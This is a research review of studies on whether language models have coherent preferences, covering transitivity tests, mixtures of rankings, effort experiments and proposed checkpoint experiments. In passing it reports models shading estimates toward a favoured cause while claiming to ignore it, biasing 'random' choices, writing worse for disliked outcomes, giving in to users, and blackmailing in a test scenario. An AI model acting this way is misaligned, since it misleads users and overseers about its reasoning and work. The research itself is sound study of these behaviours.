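In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether one noisy ranking can explain models' choices. They used seven open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters and four tasks of 50 items each. In the two tasks with right answers, models chose which of two US cities has more people, or which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life (the time half of its atoms take to decay). In the other two, they chose the funnier of two jokes, or which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice. The people came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs on each task, with four wordings, both orders and random letters as labels.

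Their test uses a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. Write $p_{ij}$ for the probability that the model chooses $i$ over $j$. If $p_{ij}$ and $p_{jk}$ are both at least one half, the condition requires that

$$p_{ik} \ge \max(p_{ij}, p_{jk})$$

Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity then requires it to pick A over C at least 80% of the time. If it does so only 60% of the time, it violates the condition by 20 percentage points, even though its preferences do not form a cycle.

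The condition follows from the usual model of a noisy ranking, in which each item has a fixed score and every comparison has the same amount of random error. The probability of choosing one item over another then depends only on the gap between their scores, and it rises as the gap widens. The gap between A and C is the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, so A must beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C.

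A limited sample of answers will sometimes break the rule by chance, so the researchers simulated 1,000 sets of answers from a ranking that obeyed it. For nearly every model and task, the real answers violated the rule more than the simulated ones. On the moral dilemmas, the average excess ranged from 2.6 to 9.2 percentage points. These departures are modest, and a single ranking could still predict most choices well.

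Chawla and colleagues also found violations when they analyzed each combination of wording and order separately, and they conclude that neither wording nor order is responsible. This does not fully rule out order, because within each combination the lower-numbered item in the researchers' list either always came first or always came second. A tendency to pick the first option would therefore favor some items over others and could create violations by itself. Pooling the two orders cancels this tendency if it is constant, but the pooled analysis also mixed the four wordings.

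The researchers include the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted among the models their test rejects. But that model gives each outcome its own variance, and strong stochastic transitivity is guaranteed only if the noise is the same for every item. Suppose A has a mean of 2 and B a mean of 1, both with a variance of 0.5, while C has a mean of 0 and a variance of 8.5. A then beats B 84% of the time and B beats C 63% of the time. Although all the choices come from a single ranking, A beats C only 75% of the time, not the 84% or more that strong stochastic transitivity requires.

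A cycle in a model's majority choices is harder to explain as noise, because in any Thurstonian model the outcome with the higher mean wins more than half the time. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Unless those majorities arose by chance, no single ranking with independent noise fits them.

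### Mixing several rankings

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several consistent rankings and uses one at a time. For each answer, it first draws a ranking at random, with some rankings more likely than others. It may then ignore the ranking and flip a coin. Otherwise, it compares the two items' scores on that ranking, and the item with the higher score is more likely to win. The probability of choosing $i$ over $j$ is

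$$p_{ij} = \sum_k \pi_k \left[ \frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1 - \alpha_k)\, \sigma(\theta_{ik} - \theta_{jk}) \right]$$

where $\pi_k$ is how often the model uses ranking $k$, $\alpha_k$ is the chance of a coin flip, $\theta_{ik}$ is the score of item $i$ on that ranking, and $\sigma$ converts the difference in scores into a probability.

Three rankings are enough to produce a cycle. Suppose a model uses the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often and never makes a mistake. It will then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. The French mathematician Condorcet described the same paradox in voting in 1785.

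The researchers allowed up to five rankings and calculated the effective number from how often the model used each. Two equally common rankings count as 2, while two that the model uses 90% and 10% of the time count as about 1.4. An asterisk marks fits that did not settle reliably.

| Source of the choices | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
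| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| People | 2.57 | – | – | – |

The human answers to the moral dilemmas split into three rankings. The main one, with a weight of 59%, resembles Gemma 4's only ranking (a correlation of 0.68), which favors saving children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. The second, with a weight of 26%, favors saving doctors and executives over children and pregnant women. We would expect several rankings, because the answers came from many people. Chawla and colleagues argue that a single model can also hold several sets of values, because it learned from many authors with incompatible values.

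The high numbers are somewhat uncertain. DeepSeek's 4.89 is almost the maximum the fit allowed, so it may only reflect choices irregular enough to use every available ranking. When the researchers tested their method on artificial data, it recovered the scores almost perfectly if there was one ranking. With five, it got the general order right but made larger errors, especially on the rarest rankings. It also performed poorly when most choices were coin flips, or when there were many rankings that closely resembled each other.

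A model can also violate transitivity without the method finding several rankings. Gemma 4 violated the condition slightly more than GPT-OSS on the moral dilemmas (3.3 points compared with 2.6), yet the fit gave Gemma one ranking and GPT-OSS nearly four. Gemma may have quirks about particular pairs that post-training has enlarged, as sharpening turned a 55% preference into a 77% one in the earlier example. Repeating the question would not average out such a quirk, because the model would lean the same way every time.

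A better check is to predict choices on pairs left out of the fitting. Several rankings predicted these choices as well as or better than one ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives. The gains were small or absent on city populations and jokes. The paper attributes this to the fits finding close to one ranking on both, but its table shows more than two rankings for four models on city populations. Some of those extra rankings may not correspond to anything stable in the models.

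### Plural values or confusion about facts?

The two factual tasks needed about as many rankings as the two subjective ones. Averaged over the seven models, the effective number of rankings was 2.8 for moral dilemmas, 2.4 for half-lives, 2.3 for city populations and 2.0 for jokes. Four of the seven models needed about two or more rankings for half-lives, which plural values can't explain because half-lives are matters of fact.

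Much of this comes from confusion about particular items. Denver is the 19th largest US city, but DeepSeek-R1 14B placed it third in two of its rankings, nearly level with New York, and 41st in its most common ranking. Qwen 2.5 14B was similarly inconsistent about Louisville. Chawla and colleagues accept that the factual rankings reflect confusion but interpret the moral ones as plural values. The mixture model cannot distinguish confusion from plural values, because it uses only the number of times each item beat each other item. The researchers acknowledge that correlated errors could also produce the same pattern. For example, a model that sometimes answered whom to save when asked whom to sacrifice would seem to have a second, reversed moral ranking.

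Factual comparisons are therefore a necessary control, because using several rankings for value questions is evidence of plural values only to the extent that the model uses fewer for equally hard factual questions. Gemma 3 12B comes closest to showing such a difference, with one ranking on both factual tasks and about two on moral dilemmas. But the control also has to match how much the model knows. The researchers suggest that a model with partial knowledge of half-lives switches between several rankings, while one with no knowledge uses a single uninformative ranking, so a single ranking can reflect either knowledge or ignorance.

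DeepSeek-R1 14B provides a rough test of reasoning, because its developers made it by training a Qwen 2.5 base model on reasoning traces. Its answers needed more rankings than those of Qwen's own assistant for moral dilemmas (4.89 compared with 2.81) and about the same number for city populations. If written reasoning applied the same few principles each time, we would expect DeepSeek's answers to need fewer rankings. Its reasoning may instead use a different principle in each answer, much as the reasoning of Liu and colleagues' models seemed to support different sides on different questions. The Qwen figure for moral dilemmas comes from one of the unreliable fits, so that comparison is only suggestive.

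The mixture study weakens the claim that models have reduced their moral values to one principle that decides every case, at least for models of this size. It also weakens a simple version of narrowing, in which post-training leaves a model with one ranking for everything, because Gemma 4 had one ranking for moral dilemmas and about three for jokes. The models may still be imitating many writers, and they may also have trouble understanding the questions or knowing the answers.

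### Do models work harder for outcomes they prefer?

Even a perfectly consistent ranking might affect only a model's answers to questions about outcomes. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested whether models do better work for rewards they prefer. It fitted a separate ranking for each of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, in each of four domains. Three domains covered numbers of lives saved, grouped by religion, country or animal species, and the fourth covered political policies. The rankings predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices, and they almost always placed saving more lives above saving fewer from the same group.

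The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts and postmortems (reports on why something went wrong), and translated Chinese passages into English. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's text won. In one version of the prompt, the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two texts without seeing the outcomes.

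The researchers ran three more comparisons to check that the models could vary the quality of their work and that the judges would notice. One added an appeal for maximum effort, one called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled", and one compared a harmful outcome with no outcome at all. The table shows how often the first condition in each row won, excluding ties.

| Comparison | Essays | Grant abstracts | Postmortems | Translations | Average |
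|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred or dispreferred outcome | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% | 51.2% |
| Appeal for effort or none | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or none | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% | 40.5% |

Preferred outcomes did not reliably improve the writing in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas the appeal for effort did in 25 and the "world-class" prompt in 10. The 95% interval for the effect of preferred outcomes runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so a small effect is still possible, but it would be at most about a seventh as large as that of the appeal for effort. The judges declared a tie in just over half of the 8,400 main comparisons.

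The texts show the same contrast. An appeal for effort made postmortems about 66 words longer and essays about 17 words longer, and it improved features such as the depth of an essay's argument. A preferred outcome added about two words to the postmortems and less than one word to the essays. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference.

In an online discussion of the study, one commenter suggested the models could tell the scenario was fake. One of the researchers replied that harmful outcomes in the same kind of prompt did change the models' work, and that the models' written reasoning seldom showed suspicion. Another commenter asked whether the models were already writing as well as they could. The researcher pointed out that preferred outcomes did no better than the ordinary prompt (48.6%), while the appeal for effort easily beat it. The same commenter also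 suggested that post-training may have broken the link between how much a model likes an outcome and how well it writes, since developers train models to write well whatever the subject. Nobody has run the experiment on base models, so this remains open.

The harmful outcomes complicate the researchers' conclusion that measured preferences do not motivate models. These outcomes included research on bioweapons that target ethnic groups, which a model would almost certainly rank near the bottom if asked. When models write worse for such an outcome, a preference may be guiding what they do. The researchers suspect that models learned this aversion in post-training, but a preference learned that way can still guide action.

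The main data contain a hint of the same pattern. In the 10% of comparisons with the widest utility gap, the preferred outcome won 57.3% of the time. The researchers attribute this to models writing worse for policies they ranked low. Across all comparisons, though, a wider gap did not reliably lead to more wins.

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar asymmetry. Telling models that a task was meaningless reliably made their work worse, but encouragement on the same task, such as the promise of $1,000, had uneven results. The researchers also asked five models to rate their motivation to do various tasks from 0 to 100. The ratings correlated with the quality of the work (0.33 to 0.41), but the tasks differed in difficulty, which could affect both. For example, a model asked to count to a billion may report little motivation and will do badly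 whether or not motivation matters.

### Choices that follow the ranking

The evidence that preferences guide behavior is stronger for choices than for effort. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, and measured how often each model chose the option with the highest utility in its fitted ranking. This share rose with capability and exceeded 60% in the largest models, compared with 36.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. They conclude that models increasingly use their utilities to make decisions.

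The 60% result is hard to judge because the paper does not give the number of questions or the number of options in each. Guessing would score 10% with ten options but 50% with two. The open-ended questions are also just another way of asking for a preference, since no painting is actually at risk. A model could pass without using a utility function by naming the museum's most famous painting in both formats. The result shows that a preference can stay the same when the question format changes, but it does not show that the preference guides action.

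Models' choices in games only partly match their measured preferences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers to direct questions, then used them to predict choices in the final round of several games, when the model had no later rounds to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself would receive. Errors about its partner's payoff and the environment varied with the game and the model.

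In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence that stated preferences affect choices. They asked models to rate 100 leisure activities in Los Angeles. In separate conversations, they asked the model to settle a debate among a group of friends by picking one of two activities at random. GPT-5.5 picked activities it had rated highly much more often than those it had rated low, with a correlation of 0.82 between an activity's rating and how often it was picked.

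Giving GPT-5.5 a clock as a source of random numbers reduced the correlation only to 0.53. The model often looked at the time and then decided which digits would favor which activity. With a coin-flip tool, which leaves less room for interpretation, the correlation fell to 0.14. The model might have been choosing what it thought was best for the friends, since its ratings of how good each activity would be for them were similar to its own preferences. Betley and colleagues could not rule this out, but they found that the model's own preferences usually explained the choices better. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at the maximum reasoning setting.

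In another of their experiments, a user asked for the most accurate possible estimate of a quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that a donation would go to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave estimates on the good cause's side about 90% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-5.6. Claude models often revised their estimates until they crossed the threshold, while stating that they were ignoring it.

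The donation result seems to conflict with the essay competition, because in both cases a good outcome depends on what the model writes. But a model can secure the donation just by changing a number, whereas to win the competition it must write better than it would by default. In an exploratory experiment by Betley and colleagues, models tried harder to complete a money transfer when they favored the recipient, which suggests that preferences can affect effort too. The donation bet used generic good and bad causes instead of outcomes from each model's own ranking, so it does not show that a fitted utility function would predict the bias.

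The essay result weakens the view that systematized values have become goals that models work toward. It also weakens a strong version of imitation, in which a model plays a character who cares about the outcomes, because such a character would presumably try harder to save 60 people than to save one cockroach. Models could still have learned what people usually say they prefer, become firmer in those answers through post-training, or just become better at giving them.

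The leisure activity results suggest that getting better at following the question is not the full explanation. A model that had only improved in that way would have picked at random when the friends asked it to. Instead, the actual model's ratings from a separate task predicted its choices. A character with stable tastes would behave this way, whether those tastes came from human text, post-training or a few general principles.

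## Experiments that could tell the explanations apart

Capable models differ from weaker ones in several ways at once, so telling the explanations apart requires experiments that change one thing at a time. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only one that applies.

| Experiment | Reasoning compresses values | Imitation of human text | Post-training narrows answers | Better answering |
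|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same choices at every checkpoint | Largest rise when the model learns to reason | Base model already has most of the final ranking | Decisiveness jumps at SFT or DPO | Rise once the model learns the format |
| Reasoning on and off | Reasoning helps, irrelevant text does not | Little change | Firmer answers, same ranking | Largest gain on pairs that are hard to read |
| Factual baseline | Values gain more than facts | Similar gains | Similar gains | Similar gains |
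| Equal decisiveness | Gain remains | Gain from model size remains | Gain disappears | Only the gain from fewer misreadings remains |
| Number of principles | Fewer principles predict new choices | No fewer | No fewer | No fewer, but all predictions improve |
| Consistent or contradictory authors | Learning to reason makes even the contradictory model coherent | Coherence follows the text | All models become firmer | No difference if models answer equally well |
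| Reinforcement learning on mathematics or code | Choices about values become more coherent | Little change | Little change, because variety survives | Values gain only as much as facts |

### The same choices at every checkpoint

Researchers could test every released checkpoint of Olmo 3 on the same few hundred pairs of outcomes. They would need a prompt format that a base model can handle, such as plain lines marked "User" and "Assistant". They would also need to measure the exact probabilities of the two answer letters at every checkpoint, with each pair shown in both orders. Ajayi and colleagues scored GLM-4.5 Base and its post-trained version in different ways, which made the two hard to compare.

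If the base model's ranking barely predicted the released model's, the released model's ranking could not come mainly from imitating pre-training text. If coherence rose sharply during a training stage that did not reduce the variety of answers, narrowing could not explain the rise.

Huang and Cai (2026) used this design in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* to study how readily models give in to a user. They tested 741 checkpoints from 30 training histories. In each trial, the model read a short account of a moral situation, such as one by someone who baked peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers wrote the model's first verdict so that every checkpoint started from the same answer. The user then stated an opinion, challenged the verdict or made a neutral remark, and the researchers measured how likely the model was to change its verdict.

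Most of the models already gave in to users before post-training. Pressure made a model more likely to abandon its verdict, and the size of that increase changed by a median of only 11 percentage points, in either direction, between the base model and the released one. But the accounts on which a model gave in changed greatly. For six released models, Huang and Cai predicted the effect of pressure on each of 240 accounts, after allowing for how an earlier checkpoint answered without pressure. Using the base model's pattern of giving in as a predictor removed at most 15% of the remaining error, while using the pattern from the model's own DPO checkpoint removed 85% to 98%.

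A base model and the assistant trained from it might have similar cycle rates but rank the outcomes quite differently, so researchers should compare their rankings as well as their coherence scores.

Checkpoints from the end of each training stage may be too far apart to show when a change happened. Bhatia and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 100 or 500 steps. In one Llama 3 model, the share of neutral answers about immigration was already close to its peak after 9% of SFT.

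Base models might also do better if they did not have to reply with a letter. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) generated summaries with the final version of a model, then measured the probability that the base, SFT, DPO and reinforcement-learning checkpoints assigned to each summary. Researchers could measure the probabilities of sentences such as "I would rather have the kayak" and "I would rather have the cloud storage" in the same way. Some phrases are rarer or longer than others, so researchers would have to subtract each sentence's log probability without the question from its log probability after the question.

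### Reasoning on and off, with controls

Turning on reasoning mode adds text before the answer, gives the model more computation and often changes the instructions. To find out which of these matters, researchers could ask about the same pairs under four conditions at each stage of training:

- The model answers immediately.
- The model reasons first.
- Irrelevant text of the same length comes before the answer.
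- Another model's reasoning about the same pair comes before the answer, with its verdict removed.

If irrelevant text reduced preference cycles as much as reasoning did, the content of the reasoning could not be the cause. If borrowed reasoning worked as well as the model's own, the model would not need to work out the principles itself. Removing the verdict prevents the model from simply copying it.

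Researchers could also have the model write one principle at the start and put that text before every question. When a model reasons separately about each question, it can justify each choice with a different principle. If one fixed principle removed as many cycles as separate reasoning, that would be good evidence that a few principles are enough to produce the coherence.

*Principled Under Pressure* and *MoReBench* used similar controls on individual choices, and the same controls would work when measuring a whole ranking.

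Models may not need written reasoning to become coherent. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) trained six models, either to answer directly or to reason first. One test measured distortion, meaning how much a model's beliefs shifted when the researchers introduced payoffs. A coherent agent's beliefs should not shift. When the original models answered directly, their distortion scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.24. After training on direct answers, the scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.12. Training on written reasoning reduced distortion in the four smaller models. In the two larger ones, it often did no better than asking the original model to reason.

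Researchers should therefore also test each checkpoint with reasoning off, since any remaining gain must be in the weights. Huang and Cai switched off reasoning in the Olmo 3 Think models by giving them an empty reasoning block. A model may answer badly because this format is unfamiliar, which would look like a loss of coherence.

### Factual rankings as a baseline

If a model becomes more coherent on factual comparisons as well as value comparisons, the cause is probably something general, such as better reading comprehension or more decisive answers.

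Suppose, with invented numbers, that some training lowers the cycle rate from 18% to 4% for values and from 16% to 3% for facts. The rate falls 14 points for values and 13 for facts, so only one point of the improvement is specific to values.

Even that one-point difference could be noise. If each rate came from 2,000 independent sets of three items, the difference between the two improvements would have a standard error of about 1.3 points. Its direction also depends on the scale. Measured as a ratio, factual cycles improved more, becoming 5.3 times rarer while value cycles became 4.5 times rarer. If factual cycles had fallen only from 16% to 12%, the gain specific to values would be 10 points, which would be much harder to dismiss.

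Equal gains would count against compression as the cause but would not help to choose among the other three explanations.

The factual questions should be as easy to read and as uncertain as the value questions, and they should carry no stakes, because payoffs can distort a model's beliefs. Chawla and colleagues used a factual baseline in their test for a single ranking. Huang and Cai repeated their experiment with 240 factual claims and again found that a model's own DPO checkpoint predicted its final behavior much better than the base model did, so the pattern is not specific to moral judgments.

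### Cycles at equal decisiveness

Because sharpening alone can remove most cycles, researchers should rescale the models' log odds until the models are equally decisive on average, then recalculate the cycle rate. If they have the exact probabilities, they can do this without asking the models more questions.

In an invented example, a base model picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, but it also picks C over A 55% of the time, which is inconsistent. If researchers ask about each pair once, the answers form a cycle 27% of the time. After post-training, the model picks A over B and B over C 92% of the time and A over C 99% of the time, and its cycle rate is about 1%. Dividing its log odds by about 10 makes it only as decisive as the base model and raises its cycle rate to 24%. So only about 3 points of the 26-point drop came from a better ranking, and the rest came from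 greater decisiveness.

This small gain still matters because post-training changed which of A and C the model chooses more often, and that removed the cycle in the base model's more frequent choices. Dividing the log odds never moves a probability across 50%, so researchers should also count cycles among the more frequent choices. If post-training only sharpened the model's preferences, that count would stay the same.

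Adjusting for decisiveness is harder when a model tends to favor one position. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, one Nemotron model had a raw decisiveness of 98.2 out of 100, but its answers were consistent across the two orders only 69.8% of the time. The model seems to have been almost certain of each answer, but quite often almost certain of the opposite answer when the options were swapped. Averaging the two orders would make this look like a mild preference. Researchers should therefore estimate the lean toward one position and subtract it from the log odds before they equalize decisiveness.

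### How few principles predict a new conflict?

To test compression, researchers could measure how many principles they need to predict a model's choices. People would rate each outcome on about 20 features, such as deaths prevented, honesty, fairness and money gained. Researchers would fit the model's choices between some of the outcomes using only the two most useful features, then the three most useful, and so on. They would then use each fit to predict the model's choices between new outcomes on which the features conflict.

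Higher accuracy alone would not show compression, because steadier answers are easier to predict whatever produces them. Researchers would also need to estimate the highest accuracy possible, which they could do by asking the model the same questions twice and checking how well its first answers predict its second. The figures below are invented.

| | Accuracy with two features | Accuracy with eight features | Ceiling |
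|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 65% | 80% | 82% |
| With reasoning, if values are compressed | 84% | 86% | 88% |
| With reasoning, if answers are only steadier | 68% | 86% | 88% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Without reasoning, two features improve on guessing by 15 percentage points out of a possible 32, or 47%. If reasoning compresses the model's values, the improvement is 34 points out of a possible 38, or 89%. If reasoning only makes the answers steadier, the improvement is 18 points out of 38, still 47%.

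Finding that a model's choices follow a few principles would not by itself show that reasoning had compressed its values, because the model could also have learned simple values from text. Running the same analysis on people's choices would help. If it took eight features to describe people's choices and only two to describe the model's, it would be hard to argue that the model was just imitating people.

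Researchers should first check that a method works on a model whose values they already know. Buchanan and Foster did this with the two copies of Llama they had trained to have different attitudes to risk. Their method accurately recovered both attitudes from choices between portfolios that the copies had not seen in training. To check a test of compression, researchers could train one copy of a model on a single principle and another on ten separate rules. If the test could not distinguish these copies, its results on ordinary models would mean little.

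The rated features might also leave out the principle behind a model's preferences. For example, if those preferences depended only on how reversible an outcome was, but nobody had rated reversibility, they might seem to depend on many features.

### Text by consistent and contradictory authors

The clearest test of imitation would be to change the text that models learn from. Researchers could train small models from scratch on text in which invented authors choose between invented drinks. Because the drinks appear nowhere else, the models could not learn a ranking of them from other writing.

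In one version of the text, every author would follow the same ranking. In another, a third of the authors would consistently follow each of the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two-to-one majorities would then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as in Condorcet's paradox. In the last version, each author would choose between any two options at random, with the same two-to-one odds, and so would often contradict themselves.

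A model that imitates text should have coherent preferences after training on the first version. After training on either of the other two, its preferences should form cycles a third of the time if the prompt doesn't name an author. If the prompt does name one, the model trained on consistent authors should become coherent, but not the one trained on contradictory authors. The three versions would need to match in length, vocabulary and how often each drink appears. They should also include the same facts about the drinks, so that researchers can check whether the models learned them equally well.

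Researchers could then give all three models the same post-training. If the models became equally coherent, imitation of pre-training text could not be the main cause. If the model that learned from contradictory authors became decisive but its preferences still formed cycles, narrowing would explain its confidence but could not produce a consistent ranking. If it became coherent only after training to reason, that would support the compression explanation.

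Liu and colleagues varied the mixture of opinions during post-training. Another approach is to swap fine-tuning data between models with different pre-training. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did this with OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They trained each model on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three random seeds each, and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as whether mentioning a figure of 74% raised the share of a budget that a model allocated.

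The models' biases grouped more clearly by pre-training than by fine-tuning data. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups, grouping by pre-training scored 0.104, grouping by fine-tuning data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. Even the pre-training groups were loose, and OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture. However, Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained.

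Huang and Cai found that models with the same base can behave very differently. Hermes 3 and Meta's assistant both come from Llama 3.1 8B. In the peanut case, when a user gave an opposing opinion, the chance that Hermes 3 would abandon its verdict rose from 12% to 94%, while the chance for Meta's model rose only from 49% to 60%. The two studies are compatible if pre-training sets a model's broad tendencies and post-training determines how it responds to particular cases.

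Swapping post-training data between models with different pre-training could test whether their preferences imitate pre-training text and post-training only sharpens them. If so, models with the same pre-training should rank options similarly, while models with the same post-training data should be similarly decisive. If both rankings and decisiveness depended on the post-training data instead, post-training would be producing the rankings too.

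Researchers should test models both before and after post-training, because later training can weaken the effects of earlier text. In one scenario in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nemotron models trained on written principles blackmailed in 0% of cases before supervised fine-tuning (SFT), compared with 19% for models trained on ordinary text. After SFT, the rates were 31.5% and 37%.

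### Reinforcement learning on mathematics or code alone

If learning to reason compresses a model's values, training it only on mathematics or code might make its choices about values more coherent. The Olmo 3 RL-Zero models make this experiment fairly easy to run because they were trained without SFT or DPO. They also kept nearly all of the base model's variety, so a loss of variety could explain little of any gain in coherence.

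Researchers should test the models with and without written reasoning, to see whether any gain in coherence is in the weights. They should also include factual comparisons. They should avoid choices between gambles, because a model trained on mathematics can just calculate the expected payoff.

Huang and Cai's results suggest that this kind of training may leave much of a model's behavior unchanged. They used the base model's pattern of giving in to predict the pattern in each released 7B model, and the table shows how much of the remaining error this removed.

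| Released Olmo 3 model | Error removed |
|---|---|
| RL-Zero, mathematics | 94% |
| RL-Zero, code | 91% |
| RL-Zero, general | 81% |
| RL-Zero, mixed tasks | 58% |
| RL-Zero, instruction following | 33% |
| Instruct | 9% |
| Think | 4% |

After reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, the RL-Zero models still gave in to users on much the same accounts as the base model did. If preferences behave the same way, learning to solve math or coding problems does not reorganize a model's values. But giving in to a user differs from ranking outcomes, and the RL-Zero models also had much less post-training than the Instruct and Think models.

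In another experiment, training on arithmetic did affect unrelated behavior. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach one-billion-parameter models to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The models had already learned during SFT to refuse harmful requests. They learned the new task but refused fewer harmful requests afterwards. Reinforcement learning may weaken behaviors learned in SFT more easily than tendencies from pre-training, so researchers should train both a base model and an SFT model this way, then test the values of each.

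If the value choices did not become more coherent, researchers would need to know that their test could have detected a change. They could check this by running the test on a model trained directly for coherence. In *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, training on direct answers also helped with subjects left out of the training. For five of the six models, the error on those subjects was within 0.03 of the error on the training subjects, and for the sixth it was lower.

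### What could make the results misleading

Base models often fail to answer forced choices, and leaving out the failures can bias the results. Huang and Cai marked checkpoints that failed a test with known answers. Many early checkpoints failed when the prompt used a chat format, so they could study these only with plain "User" and "Assistant" lines. But some released models behaved rather differently with those plain lines than in their normal chat format. Researchers may therefore have to choose between a prompt that works at every checkpoint and one that shows how the released model normally behaves.

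The name of a training stage is also a poor guide to its data, because developers now include instruction examples in pre-training text. At the end of the first part of Olmo 3 7B's pre-training, a user's opposing opinion made the model 24 percentage points more likely to change its verdict. The effect was 59 points within 2,000 steps after the developers added data that included instructions. Apertus v1 8B's pre-training also included instruction-style text, but the effect was much smaller until SFT. A rise in coherence before post-training could therefore come from imitating ordinary writers or from early training as an assistant, and telling which would require detailed records of the data.

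Distillation causes a similar problem when researchers compare models of different sizes. A small model might have inherited its coherence from a larger teacher, which would hide an effect of size. Researchers could avoid this by training every model from scratch on the same human-written text.

Training can also damage a model in ways that look like a change in its values. Some of the altered models that Arcadia Alignment tested became less decisive and brought up their training material unprompted. In the Qwen models trained on invented documents, 15.2% of completions mentioned a fictional AI system or the laboratory behind it. Any experiment that trains new models therefore needs a comparison model trained on the same amount of neutral text.

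The explanations may also depend on each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that consistent text alone reduces cycles by 5 points, post-training alone by 2, and the two together by 20. The other 13 points would come from the combination, because post-training removes many cycles only when the model already has a preference order to strengthen. Experiments that changed one factor at a time would miss most of the effect, so researchers should test each kind of text with and without each kind of post-training.

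Lu and colleagues found an interaction like this. They made six copies of a partly trained OLMo-2-1B model, gave each a different final 500 million tokens of pre-training text, and then put all six through identical SFT and DPO. After SFT, the copy whose pre-training ended with safety text behaved almost identically to the one whose pre-training ended with ordinary web text. After DPO, the refusal rate for harmful requests had fallen by 32 points in the web-text copy and by 24 points in the safety-text copy. The safety text had this effect only when it came last. It also made almost no difference when the researchers started from a checkpoint already trained on about 4 trillion tokens, so an interaction in a small, lightly trained model may not appear in a fully trained one.
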